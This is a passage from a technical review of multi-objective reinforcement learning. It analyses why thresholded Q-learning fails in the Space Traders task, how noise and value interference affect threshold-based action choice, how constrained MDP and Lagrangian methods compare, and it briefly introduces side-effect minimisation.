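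Ding and colleagues then swapped the travel times between the two legs, which makes ID the best policy, with an average time of 15.5 compared with 18.7 for DI. MOSS still chose DI in every run. They attribute this to exploration, because the agent counts all its training episodes, including those in which it tries a risky route out. If it reaches B in less than 97.8% of them, a direct return scores below 0.88, even if the agent would normally take the indirect route out, which always reaches B.

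Ding and colleagues also tried a version that collects statistics only while the agent follows its current policy, but this failed too. One reason may be that both ID and DI are stable, even with exact statistics. A trader that follows ID would fall to 81% if it changed only its route out, and would take longer if it changed only its return. The same is true for DI. Switching between them requires changing both routes at once. Exploration may thus have pushed MOSS towards DI in both tasks, and DI happened to be correct in the original one.

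In the last method, the agent picks one of the nine policies before it leaves A and follows it for the whole trip. It learns the average success rate and time of each policy and applies the threshold to those averages. This worked in 59 of 60 runs across the three versions of the task, which is good evidence that choosing actions separately in each state causes the failures.

The method is impractical for larger tasks because the number of deterministic policies is |A| to the power |S|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With three actions, there are 9 policies for two states, 59,049 for ten states, and about 3.5 billion for 20 states.

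### Storing trajectories or sets of values

Another approach is to store more information for each state. Ding and colleagues describe K-learning, which Vincent proposed in 2024. Its Q-values and a second set of estimates, called K-values, both depend on the whole trajectory so far instead of only the current state. The trader can therefore learn one action for B after a direct trip and another after an indirect trip. K-learning found the best policy under SER in most runs on the tasks that Vamplew and colleagues had used.

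However, the memory needed to store these values in a table grows exponentially with the number of states. A task with 20 successive states and two possible continuations from each has more than a million complete trajectories.

Planners can instead delay the choice until they have calculated the results for the whole task. MOLAO\*, a search algorithm by Bryce and colleagues, stores all undominated combinations of cost and success probability for each state. In Space Traders, it would keep all three return routes at B and combine them with the three routes out. Five of the nine resulting policies are undominated, and the planner can pick DI from these by its average over the whole trip.

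These sets can also grow exponentially as the planner works backwards from the end of the task. Bryce and colleagues reduce them by dropping options that are at most slightly better than another. *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2023) introduces heuristics for this kind of search and gives assumptions under which multi-objective value iteration converges.

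The planners require the transition probabilities. Some learning algorithms store sets of values without them, but Vamplew and colleagues identify two obstacles. After choosing a policy at the start, the agent needs to know which action that policy takes in each later state, and existing algorithms don't always provide this when transitions are random. Ordinary neural networks also can't store sets whose size varies from state to state.

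### Tasks that avoid the problem

The formula for U helps explain which tasks are affected. With a weighted sum, an action's score is p times the weighted sum of its Q-values, plus terms that are the same for every action in that state, so the best action doesn't depend on p or E. With a threshold, the best action can depend on them, because they determine whether each action passes.

Like a weighted sum, strict lexicographic order avoids the problem because multiplying all the values by p and adding the same vector to each doesn't change their order. Ding and colleagues suggest that their findings don't affect the method of Skalse and colleagues because it optimises ESR. But Skalse and colleagues rank policies by their expected returns, so strict order seems the better explanation.

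If neither the environment nor the policy is random, every episode is the same. Many standard test tasks are deterministic. Ding and colleagues note that the first widely used benchmark collection had three fully deterministic environments and one with a single random state. Some newer benchmarks are random only in where the agent starts. This may be why researchers didn't notice the problem earlier.

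ESR also avoids this problem, because it evaluates each episode separately and the agent only needs a record of the current one. But ESR can't represent the trader's aim of succeeding on 88% of trips. A single trip either succeeds or fails, so a threshold on every trip makes the trader choose II, which takes 22 units of time.

A penalty for failed trips doesn't help. If each failure adds c to the time, DI scores better than II only when c is below 75, and better than teleporting out and returning indirectly only when c is above 120. No value of c satisfies both conditions. With a fixed penalty, ESR amounts to a weighted sum of success rate and time, and no weighted sum selects DI.

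### Distributions and direct policy search

Ding and colleagues suggest that future work use methods that learn the whole distribution of returns. Existing methods of this kind, such as that of Chouaki and colleagues, often target ESR. For SER, a distribution learned at B would not be enough. It would show that going back directly succeeds nine times in ten, which the trader already knows, but not how many trips fail before reaching B.

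Methods that adjust the policy directly are more promising for this problem, because they can evaluate a policy by its average over all episodes. They can also change both routes gradually. Suppose a trader that follows ID starts going out directly on 1% of its trips and returning indirectly on 0.9% of the trips that reach B. Its success rate stays at 90%, and its average time falls by about 0.05. Repeating such changes moves the policy towards DI without the success rate falling below the threshold.

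However, these methods may settle on a policy that chooses at random, which is unacceptable in some applications. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Röpke and others in which policies trained this way usually became almost deterministic, even with non-linear utility functions. But in Space Traders, some random policies meet the threshold and are faster than DI, so there would have to be some way to restrict the trader to deterministic policies.

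Ding and colleagues also suggest letting the agent commit to a policy for part of an episode and switch only in states where the next state is certain. This would leave fewer policies to compare in tasks with little randomness, but it would not help in Space Traders, where both states have random transitions.

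## Noisy value estimates and unstable action choice

The Space Traders results described so far come from agents whose learning rate fell to zero during training. With a constant rate, the same algorithms learn different policies in different runs, and some of those policies miss the threshold. The value estimates never stop fluctuating, and when an estimate is near the threshold, a small fluctuation can switch the agent to a different action.

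### How a threshold magnifies an error

Suppose an agent has one objective and each of its value estimates is within e of the true value. The estimate for the better action can be too low by at most e, and the estimate for the other action can be too high by at most e, so the agent can choose the worse action only if its true value is at most 2e lower. Ding and colleagues point out that a similar limit holds for a weighted sum of objectives, but not for a threshold.

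In the paper's example, one action has values (10, 5) and another has (8.5, 6). As in its other experiments, the utility is the second value, minus 100 if the first value is below its threshold, which is 8.8 here. (The paper prints 0.88, which must be a slip, because both actions would then pass and the second would be better.) The first action is worth 5 and the second is worth −94. If the agent overestimates the 8.5 by 0.5, the second action appears to pass and to be worth 6. The agent takes it and gets −94 instead of 5, a loss of 99. With a penalty of 1,000, the loss from the same error would be 999.

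Most of that loss comes from the penalty. Under TLO, an action that passes by mistake falls short of the threshold by no more than the error. This shortfall hardly matters if the threshold is a rough preference, but matters a great deal if it is a legal limit. When a good action fails by mistake, the loss on objective 2 can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the values are (9, 1000) and (12, 1), again with a threshold of 8.8. If the agent underestimates the 9 by 0.3, it rejects the first action and gives up 999 on objective 2. A slack has the same weakness for actions near its edge.

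### How noisy a learned value is

With a constant learning rate α, every new sample has the same influence however long training has lasted. If the samples are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the estimate settles at

ασ² / (2 − α)

Ding and colleagues used α = 0.01, which makes an estimate as noisy as a plain average of 199 samples.

This calculation is not in their paper. In Space Traders, a policy that succeeds on 90% of trips has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per trip, so the standard deviation of its estimated success rate is about 0.021. The threshold of 0.88 is only 0.02 below the true rate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate falls below the threshold about 17% of the time, and the policy is wrongly judged unacceptable. A policy that succeeds on 85% of trips is wrongly judged acceptable about 12% of the time, and one that succeeds on 81% about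 0.6% of the time.

We can also use these percentages to predict the results of the agent that picks a whole policy before it leaves A, choosing the fastest one that appears to meet the threshold. The prediction assumes independent estimates and known travel times. In the table, the letters give the routes out and back (D for direct, I for indirect, T for teleport), and the last column gives the results of Ding and colleagues.

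| Policy | Average time | True success rate | Looks acceptable | Predicted runs out of 20 | Actual runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI | 8.5 | 85% | 12% | 2.4 | 2 |
| IT | 12 | 85% | 12% | 2.1 | 1 |
| DD | 12.6 | 81% | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0 |
| DI (best) | 14.5 | 90% | 83% | 12.8 | 14 |
| ID | 19.9 | 90% | 83% | 2.2 | 2 |
| II | 22 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

The other three policies are even faster, but they succeed so rarely that they almost never look acceptable. The close match suggests that sampling noise alone can explain the wrong choices. The same calculation predicts 12.8 runs with the best policy for both the task with swapped travel times and the task with an extra state. The actual numbers were 13 and 10, respectively.

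### Constant and decaying learning rates

Ding and colleagues ran each of their methods with both kinds of learning rate. The decaying rate fell linearly from 0.01 to zero over 20,000 episodes. The table shows the final policies from 20 runs of each.

| Method | Best policy | Constant rate | Decaying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with expected rewards | DI | 13 ID, 4 II, 2 IT, 1 DI | 20 ID |
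| Redesigned reward | DI | 10 DI, 5 ID, 2 TI, 1 II, 1 IT, 1 DD | 20 DI |
| Redesigned reward, extra state | DI | 14 ID, 2 II, 2 TI, 1 IT, 1 TD | 20 ID |
| MOSS | DI | 15 DI, 3 IT, 2 TI | 20 DI |
| MOSS, times swapped | ID | 15 DI, 3 IT, 2 TI | 20 DI |
| Whole policy | DI | 14 DI, 2 ID, 2 TI, 1 II, 1 IT | 20 DI |
| Whole policy, extra state | DI | 10 DI, 4 TI, 3 ID, 3 IT | 20 DI |
| Whole policy, times swapped | ID | 13 ID, 3 DI, 2 IT, 2 TI | 19 ID, 1 DI |

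With a constant rate, 34 of the 160 runs ended with a policy that succeeds on less than 88% of trips, but none did with a decaying rate.

The whole-policy runs give the clearest evidence about noise, because that agent makes no separate choices along the way and so avoids the other problem in Space Traders. Its failures with a constant learning rate must come from errors in the estimates. With the redesigned reward, noise caused half the runs to fail. The redesign doubles both the noise and the distance between the true success value and the threshold, so the comparison is no more reliable.

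A decaying learning rate makes the result consistent, but not necessarily correct. Ordinary Q-learning found the best policy once with a constant learning rate and never with a decaying one, so its one success was due to chance.

The choice of policy also changed within runs. In one whole-policy run with a constant rate, DD briefly looked like the best policy just before episode 10,000 and again around episode 18,000, after several unlikely successes in a row, but the run ended with TI. Ding and colleagues call DD the least desirable policy, although DT, TD and TT succeed even less often. An earlier preprint by Ding and colleagues shows a comparable run with a decaying rate, which settled on DI after about 10,000 episodes.

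The variance calculation explains the improvement. If the agent follows a policy with a 90% success rate in every episode, the policy's value estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.005 with this decaying learning rate, a quarter of what it is with the constant rate. The threshold is then almost four standard deviations away. Estimates are noisier for policies that the agent tries less often.

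### Value interference

Noise also affects what the agent learns about earlier states. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2024) describe how this happens in *Value Function Interference and Greedy Action Selection in Value-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, since revised as *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. An entry in the agent's tables averages the vectors that can follow an action. If the agent keeps switching between two very different futures, the average may have a utility that neither future has.

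In the example, the agent can go from state A to B or C. In B it can collect (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), and in C its better option is (8, −3, −3). The utility is twice the first value minus the product of the other two. Both options in B are worth 9 and the better option in C is worth 7, so the agent should go to B. But if it breaks the tie in B at random, its estimate for going there moves towards the average, (7, −3, −3), which is worth 5, so it goes to C instead.

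This can't happen with a single reward or a weighted sum. Averaging two equal values gives the same value, and averaging two vectors with the same weighted sum gives a vector with that sum.

The experiments ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each of many combinations of learning rate and exploration level. With random tie-breaking, the agent chose C in the vast majority of trials over large parts of this range. Intermediate learning rates performed worst because they leave the estimate between the two vectors, where going to B looks least attractive, whereas a large rate makes the estimate jump from near one vector to near the other.

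Always choosing the lower-numbered of two tied actions reduced the number of wrong trials by 1,493, almost 30% of the total, and always choosing the higher-numbered one reduced it by 1,385. The two rules favour opposite actions, so most of the improvement must come from breaking ties consistently. However, every trial still went wrong at some settings.

In the revised version, Vamplew and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the agent changing which action it rates best during learning. When they made one of the tied options in B worse by 0.0001, the agent learned the right policy in almost all trials, even with random tie-breaking. Such a small gap was enough because nothing in this task is random, but sampling noise would hide it in Space Traders.

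The utility function in these experiments isn't a threshold, and exact ties do no harm under TLO. If two actions tie, they either both pass or have the same value on each objective with a threshold, and they have the same value on the last objective. Their average therefore ties with them too. Problems arise when an action's estimated value passes a threshold but its true value doesn't.

In the earlier example, the threshold is 8.8 and the two actions have values (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). If noise makes the agent alternate between them, the previous state's estimate approaches their average, (9.25, 5.5). This estimate meets the threshold and looks better than another route worth (9, 5.2). If the agent later settles on (10, 5), the other route would have been the better choice.

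Vamplew and colleagues say they have seen interference make learning with TLO slow and unstable in random environments, but these experiments don't isolate that case. They expect the problem to be worse with neural networks, and cite a 2022 study by Schaul and others in which the preferred actions of deep Q-networks changed extremely often during training.

Random outcomes also cause interference, and consistent tie-breaking can't prevent it. If a single action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, every episode has a utility of 9, but the average vector has a utility of 5. This is a problem only under ESR, because SER applies the utility function to the average vector.

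### Overestimates

The revised paper also tests how much Q-learning's bias towards high estimates matters, using a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto-optimal policies and a threshold on time. In each of 1,000 trials, the program drew a random preference, added an error to the true values and chose the policy that then looked best, without any learning by the agent.

Adding the same error to every value never changed the choice under a weighted sum. Under TLO, even the smallest errors caused many wrong choices, and with large errors almost every choice was wrong. The Chebyshev function fell between the two. In one case, with a limit of 13 steps and an error of 2.5, a policy that takes 14 steps rose from eighth place to first.

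Adding the same amount to every estimate has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. A designer who knew the size of the error could raise the threshold to compensate, but the size is usually unknown. An error that all actions share does not affect a slack. Errors that differed between policies also caused mistakes under a weighted sum, but far fewer than under TLO.

### What the remedies fix

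Ding and colleagues tested decaying learning rates directly with a threshold and found a large improvement. The training time needed depends on the gap between the true value and the threshold. If a policy's true success rate were 88.1%, even a plain average would need about 420,000 trips to put the estimate two standard deviations above the 88% threshold. An agent whose learning rate has reached zero also can't adapt if the task changes.

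In the convergence proofs, **tolerance bands** absorb small errors in the value estimates. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* recommends them for estimates that have not fully converged, and suggests setting the width as a percentage of the range between the best and worst estimates. The thesis compares the band with strict selection in four taxi gridworlds, but it describes a random element in only one of them, so the comparison is a weak test of how well the band handles noise.

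Skalse and colleagues mention two other options in their supplement, setting a tolerance proportional to the best value and rounding the estimates. But rounding creates new boundaries. For example, rounding to one decimal place turns 0.849 into 0.8 and 0.851 into 0.9.

All these bands compare actions with one another, so they don't help an agent decide whether a success rate is above a fixed 88%.

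A calibrated filter is another possibility. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) studies filters that keep at least one near-optimal action with a chosen probability. When the filter keeps such an action, filtering reduces value by at most the tolerance; otherwise, the reduction is at most the largest gap between action values. But the paper gives an example in which the filter always keeps an optimal action and the policy still loses 1 / (1 − γ) in value, because the agent may choose a different action from the filtered set. The paper covers only one objective. With ranked objectives, the agent makes that choice using the lower objective, so it may not take the safest action even when the filter keeps it.

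**A buffer around the threshold** makes the agent less likely to accept an unacceptable action but more likely to reject an acceptable one. Suppose the trader requires an estimated success rate of 89% to achieve a true rate of 88%. With the constant learning rate, the chance that TI looks acceptable falls from 12% to 6%, but the chance that DI looks unacceptable rises from 17% to 32%. The buffer may be worthwhile if missing the threshold is much worse than being slow. Tercan and Prabhu also used a buffer, but they did so to control oscillations that their own update rule causes even without random samples.

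Double Q-learning, which Giuseppi and Pietrabissa used with fixed cost limits, reduces overestimates but is less useful against random fluctuations. The whole-policy agent in Space Traders takes no maximum in its updates, so it has no upward bias to remove. With a constant learning rate, it still chose policies below the threshold in 14 of 60 runs. Averaging Double Q-learning's two tables makes the estimates less noisy, but only about as much as halving the learning rate would.

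Vamplew and colleagues propose distributional estimates as the remedy for interference under ESR. In the example with random outcomes, the agent would apply the utility function to each vector and then average the results, which gives the correct value of 9. They work through this calculation but don't test an agent that uses it.

Ding and colleagues suggest, again without testing it, that distributions might also help with noisy estimates. This seems unlikely in Space Traders. A trip either succeeds or fails, so the success rate fully determines the distribution for objective 1, and the agent has to estimate that rate from the same samples. The agent would need a measure of how uncertain its estimate is, but the distribution only describes how much the returns vary.

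Vamplew and colleagues also point to a 2023 method by Cai and others that avoids vector estimates. At every step, it applies the utility function to the total reward collected so far, then builds a single reward from the results that an ordinary algorithm can learn from. This removes interference under ESR and may make the agent less sensitive to overestimates. However, the agent can no longer learn policies for several preferences at once, and its values no longer show how an action affects each objective.

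## Comparison with constrained Markov decision processes

In Space Traders, the agent that compared whole policies by their average results chose well, but larger tasks have too many policies to list. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) also sets limits on averages, and there are ways to solve it without listing the policies. With K objectives, the problem is to

maximise V_K(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ τᵢ for every i < K

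Each V is the expected return from a fixed distribution of starting states, so the thresholds apply to averages, as under SER. The agent may randomize its actions and base them on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

If some policy meets every threshold, a constrained MDP is the same problem as thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) under scalarised expected returns (SER). Tercan and Prabhu point out that the order of the constraints matters only when the agent can't meet them all.

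### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve a CMDP puts a price λᵢ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each constraint:

L(π, λ) = V_K(π) + Σ λᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − τᵢ)

With the multipliers fixed, this is a weighted sum, which a standard algorithm can maximise. The agent then raises the multiplier of each constraint that the resulting policy misses and lowers the others:

λᵢ ← max( 0, λᵢ + α (τᵢ − Vᵢ(π)) )

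In Space Traders, the trader has to minimise average time while succeeding on at least 88% of trips. Suppose λ starts at 50 and the step size α is 200. A policy's score, leaving out the constant, is 50 × success rate − time. Teleporting both ways (TT) scores highest, at 36.1. But it succeeds on only 72.25% of trips, so λ rises by 200 × (0.88 − 0.7225) = 31.5. The next rounds are as follows, with T for teleport and I for indirect.

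| λ | Best policy | Success rate | Average time | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TT | 72.25% | 0 | 81.5 |
| 81.5 | TI | 85% | 8.5 | 87.5 |
| 87.5 | TI | 85% | 8.5 | 93.5 |
| 93.5 | II | 100% | 22 | 69.5 |
| 69.5 | TI | 85% | 8.5 | 75.5 |
| 75.5 | TI | 85% | 8.5 | 81.5 |

The last five rows then repeat, with four rounds of TI for every round of II. TI misses the threshold and II is slow, but a trader who follows TI on 80% of trips and II on the other 20% succeeds on exactly 88% of all trips, with an average time of 11.2.

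Knowing the right multiplier in advance would not be enough. At λ = 90, TI and II both score 68, as does every mixture of the two, so an ordinary algorithm might return any of them. Szepesvári, one of the three researchers behind the 1998 algorithm, describes this problem in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can use linear programming instead. The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and the objective and constraints are weighted sums of these numbers. In the solution for Space Traders, the trader on average teleports out 0.8 times per trip, goes out indirectly 0.2 times, and reaches planet B 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 = 0.88 times. Thresholded Q-learning does not have this last number when it chooses an action at B.

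### Policies that choose at random

Vamplew and colleagues' published averages show how much the trader gains by choosing its outbound route at random. It takes the indirect route back in every row.

| Route out | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (best deterministic policy) | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct 0.6, teleport 0.4 | 88% | 12.1 |
| Indirect 0.2, teleport 0.8 | 88% | 11.2 |
| Indirect ⅓, teleport ⅔ | 90% | 13 |

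Choosing "direct" with probability 0.6 and "teleport" with probability 0.4 saves 2.4 units of time compared with the best deterministic policy, and the optimal mixture saves 3.3. Some of this gain comes from accepting a lower success rate, but the mixture in the last row has the same 90% success rate as the deterministic policy and is still 1.5 units faster.

TLO under SER also ranks these mixtures above the deterministic policy, but thresholded Q-learning can't find them because it picks one action per state.

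A second example, from Szepesvári, shows that the best choice in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in another. The agent must maximise one objective while keeping its average on a second at or above 0. It starts in state L or state R, and only its first step counts. In R it earns 1 on both objectives. In L it can stay and earn nothing, or move and earn 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second.

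- If every episode starts in L, the agent always has to stay there.
- If three in four start in L, it can move in a third of them, because the episodes that start in R make up for the loss. It then averages 0.5 on the main objective, compared with 0.25 if it always stays.
- If half start in L, it can always move.

Strict lexicographic order avoids both complications. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: An Axiomatic Framework for Lexicographic MDPs*, prove that every finite discounted problem with strict priorities has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. They trace the difference to the independence axiom of decision theory, under which someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportion.

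A threshold violates this axiom. At B, with a threshold of 88%, the trader prefers returning directly (90%, 7.9 units of time) to returning indirectly (100%, 10 units). If one trip in ten fails before B, the success rates fall to 81% and 90%, and the preference reverses. Under strict order, the trader prefers the indirect route in both cases. Strict order violates only the axiom of continuity, because no gain in speed can make up for even a small added risk.

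Some designers can't accept random choices. Szepesvári mentions self-driving cars, where random choices make it harder to explain a decision or hold anyone accountable for it. But ruling out random choices makes the computation harder. According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with a single constraint, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. With two constraints, even finding a deterministic policy that meets both is NP-hard.

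Szepesvári's proof for two constraints uses a map of cities. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home city, and γ is ½. If it comes home every N steps, its discounted return is 1 / (1 − ½ᴺ), which is 16/15 for N = 4 and 8/7 for N = 3. On a map with four cities, the two constraints require a return of at least 16/15 and at most 16/15. Only a tour that visits every city once before coming home satisfies both, and finding such tours is a classic hard problem. It would be surprising if a filter applied to one state at a time could solve such problems in general.

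### Limits on the whole policy and on each choice

A CMDP applies each threshold once, to the average return from the start of the episode, whereas thresholded Q-learning applies it in every state. This difference causes thresholded Q-learning's failures in Space Traders. However, when a limit applies to the whole policy, the agent can benefit from deliberately failing in some episodes.

Suppose one action has a cost of 0 and always fails, while another has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the agent has to succeed in 25% of episodes at the lowest average cost, the best policy takes each action in half of the episodes. Thresholded Q-learning would always take the second action and succeed in 50% of episodes.

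In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of 0.6. With the standard formulation, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and took a long, safe route the rest of the time. When they changed the objective to count only the cost of safe runs, the average cost of successful deliveries fell from 21.8 to 19.7. Their method adds the cost so far to the state and solves the resulting problem as a CMDP.

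In Space Traders, counting only successful trips, the optimal mixture takes 12.7 units of time on average and the best deterministic policy takes 16. The mixtures' advantage therefore doesn't come from failed trips that end early.

### When the agent can't meet every limit

Suppose the trader must also keep its average time at or below 8, and a third objective is to save fuel. No policy meets this time limit while succeeding on 88% of trips, so the CMDP has no solution, and its definition does not specify which limit to relax. If the trader uses the Lagrangian method anyway, at least one constraint remains unmet however long it trains, and the multipliers can keep growing.

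TLO still ranks all the policies. If success comes first, the trader meets the 88% threshold and reduces its average time to 11.2. If time comes first, it mixes TI with TT to keep its average time to 8 units, and succeeds on 84.25% of trips. In both cases, TLO considers fuel only when policies tie.

*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) treats CMDPs and lexicographic problems as special cases of a graph of objectives in which each link has a slack. The graph is a fan for a CMDP, with every constraint linked directly to the main objective and none outranking another, and a chain for a lexicographic problem.

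Tercan and Prabhu show how to solve a thresholded problem with CMDPs even if the thresholds conflict. The designer first checks whether any policy meets threshold 1, then whether any meets thresholds 1 and 2 together, and so on until no policy meets them all. If some policy meets the first k thresholds but none meets the first k + 1, the designer then looks for a policy that gets as close as possible to threshold k + 1 while meeting the first k. The number of CMDPs to solve grows in proportion to the number of objectives. A binary search for k needs fewer, because compatible thresholds remain compatible when the last one is dropped.

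Linear programming can settle each check when the transition probabilities are known, but an agent that learns from experience has no such test. If its best policy so far succeeds on 86% of trips, a threshold of 88% may be impossible to meet, or the agent may not have learned enough yet. More test trips would measure this policy's success rate more accurately, but they couldn't rule out a better policy.

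If the agent wrongly decides that threshold 2 is infeasible, it stops searching too early and never considers the objectives ranked below that threshold. If it wrongly decides that it has met a threshold, it moves on with a policy that falls short. The second mistake can easily happen by chance, since a policy with a true success rate of 87% has about a 19% chance of reaching 88% in 1,000 test trips.

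### Slack as a series of constrained problems

Slack avoids the question of feasibility. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, showed how to turn a problem with slack into a series of CMDPs. Miura and colleagues describe the procedure in terms of costs:

1. Minimise the cost for objective 1 without constraints, and set its limit to the minimum plus the slack δ₁.
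2. Minimise the cost for objective 2 within that limit, and set its own limit to the result plus δ₂.
3. Continue in the same way, keeping all earlier limits, until the last objective.

In Space Traders, the highest possible success rate is 100%. A slack of 12 percentage points therefore gives a limit of 88%, and the second step finds the mixture with an average time of 11.2. Every problem in the series has a solution, because the best policy from one step always meets the limits for the next.

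If the planner solves each CMDP exactly, the final policy is optimal for the given slacks. Lexicographic value iteration (LVI) has no such guarantee. The exact method generally gives a randomized policy, and Pineda and colleagues showed that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

They also tested LVI with wider slacks than its guarantee allows and, by Tercan and Prabhu's account, concluded that it can still be useful in practice. Miura and colleagues later tested LVI on race tracks, a task that Pineda and colleagues had introduced. The results were uneven but often near-optimal, which supports a cautious version of that conclusion. Miura and colleagues saw a similar pattern for a hybrid car that has to plan its route and decide when to run its engine.

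They note that such fluctuations can occur because more slack on objective 1 can improve the best value for objective 2, which tightens the limit on objective 2 and leaves less room for objective 3.

Exact solutions can require a lot of computation. On an empty race track with 74,636 states and a slack of 1 for each of the first two objectives, linear programming over all states took 813 seconds. Miura and colleagues' heuristic search, which explores only promising states, took 26 to 51 seconds, depending on the version. In the larger search-and-rescue tasks, with limits of one hour and 2 gigabytes of memory, linear programming solved none of the 30 random problems in any setting, while the heuristic versions solved 17 to 28.

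These methods are for planners. A learning agent would have to estimate the best value for objective 1 before setting the limit. If it mistook the 95% success rate of the best policy it had found for the maximum, the same slack would lower the limit to 83%.

### Prior knowledge and the price of strict safety

Skalse and colleagues argue that a ranking is easier to specify than a constraint when nobody knows how much safety is attainable. In Space Traders, a designer who sets the safety constraint at 88% gives up perfect safety, perhaps without knowing that it is attainable. If pirates patrolled every route and no policy could exceed 80% safety, the same constraint would be infeasible. A strict ranking with safety first gives the safest policy in both cases.

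But safety may take a lot of time. A strictly ranked trader takes 22 units of time to succeed on every trip, and would do so even if a policy with a success rate of 99.99% took no time. Wray and colleagues added slack because of this rigidity. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities are appropriate only if the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

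Setting a slack on the whole policy addresses both concerns, because the designer doesn't have to estimate the attainable level in advance and the policy can still improve on the lower-ranked objective. However, the designer must decide how much safety to give up.

### Tests against constrained algorithms

Skalse and colleagues compared three ranked algorithms with three constrained ones. Their lexicographic DQN (LDQN) is the neural-network version of the value-based method with a small tolerance. The other two, LA2C and LPPO, adjust the policy directly. They are close to constrained methods because they use Lagrange multipliers to keep each higher objective near the best value found so far. The main difference is that this limit is learned instead of set by the designer.

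Among the constrained algorithms, RCPO had a limit on the average cost, AproPO had bounds on both reward and cost, and VaR_AC had a limit on the probability of exceeding a certain cost. The ranked algorithms minimised cost first and then maximised reward. Each algorithm had ten runs per task.

In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart. It receives more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. In GridNav, the agent receives reward for reaching a goal quickly and incurs a cost for entering unsafe squares. Each step in GridNav has a 0.1 probability of moving the agent in a random direction.

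| Algorithm | CartSafe | GridNav |
|---|---|---|
| LDQN (ranked, value-based) | Safe, highest reward of the safe agents | Safest, no reward |
| LA2C and LPPO (ranked) | Safe, lower reward | Fairly safe, highest reward |
| RCPO | Safe, second-highest reward | Fairly safe, low reward |
| AproPO | Safe, reward close to RCPO's | Unsafe, low reward |
| VaR_AC | Struggled to stay safe | Fairly safe, fairly high reward |

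LDQN's results in GridNav seem to follow from its strict priority on safety. The agent may slip at any step, so a route to the goal can carry some risk that staying away from the unsafe squares avoids. When it does, an agent that puts safety strictly first has no reason to head for the goal. The results don't prove this explanation, since LDQN may instead have failed to learn a safe route.

In the third task, a car had to cross a busy intersection, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 per collision. All the algorithms had about as many collisions as an agent that acts at random. They still increased their reward, and LA2C and RCPO did best. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the ranked agents improve the second objective if the first is too hard. A real car that failed this way would learn to reach its destination without learning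 to avoid collisions.

Overall, Skalse and colleagues consider their algorithms competitive with the state of the art. The evidence for value-based filtering is weaker than the evidence for ranking in general, because LDQN stood out in one task but received no reward in another. The results also depend on the cost limits set for the constrained algorithms, since a looser limit allows more reward and more cost.

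### What constrained methods can now guarantee

In the Lagrangian example, the average of the repeating rounds solved the problem although no single round did. Many proofs for Lagrangian methods have the same weakness because they only cover a mixture of all the policies from training, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. Using this mixture requires storing every policy and drawing one at random, and the policy drawn may violate the constraints badly. Engineers usually deploy the final policy instead, which the proofs don't cover. In Space Traders, that policy would be TI or II, depending on when training stopped.

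Earlier work had proved results for the final policy, but mostly for lookup tables or for algorithms that few people use. Lu and colleagues use a method that adds a quadratic penalty. With one constraint, it maximises

V₂(π) − (β/2) min( V₁(π) − τ₁ − λ/β, 0 )² + λ²/(2β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In Space Traders, with λ = 90 and β = 1,000, the optimal mixture scores −11.2, TI scores −11.65 and II scores −17.95. The three tied under the ordinary Lagrangian, but now the mixture wins, so the agent can learn it as a single policy.

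Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best attainable reward and violates each constraint by at most about ε. The number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted error can multiply that number by 64. The proof covers lookup tables and a simple class of policies based on fixed features, but not neural networks. In experiments with neural networks on simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as two established constrained algorithms.

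Schmid and colleagues prove that their version of the problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, the time step and the cost so far. They also bound how much safety a planner can lose when it divides a continuous space into a grid.

Ranked value-based methods have no comparable result for thresholds. The convergence theorems of Skalse and colleagues and the regret bound of Xue and colleagues concern strict order, and LVI's guarantee for slack holds only if the slack on each choice is very small. But the new results for CMDPs don't rank the constraints, so a designer who expects conflicts would still have to solve several CMDPs in order of priority. In a series with slack, an error in one solution would shift the limit for the next.

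## Limiting side effects with a ranked impact objective

A constraint or a safety objective covers only the harms its designer thought of. A robot rewarded only for delivering parcels quickly has no incentive to steer around a vase in its path. A side effect is damage to something the reward leaves out.

In 2016, Amodei and others proposed impact minimisation, in which the agent pursues its task while trying to change the rest of its environment as little as possible. Most disruptions are unwelcome unless the task requires them, so the same impact objective could make up for gaps in many different task rewards.

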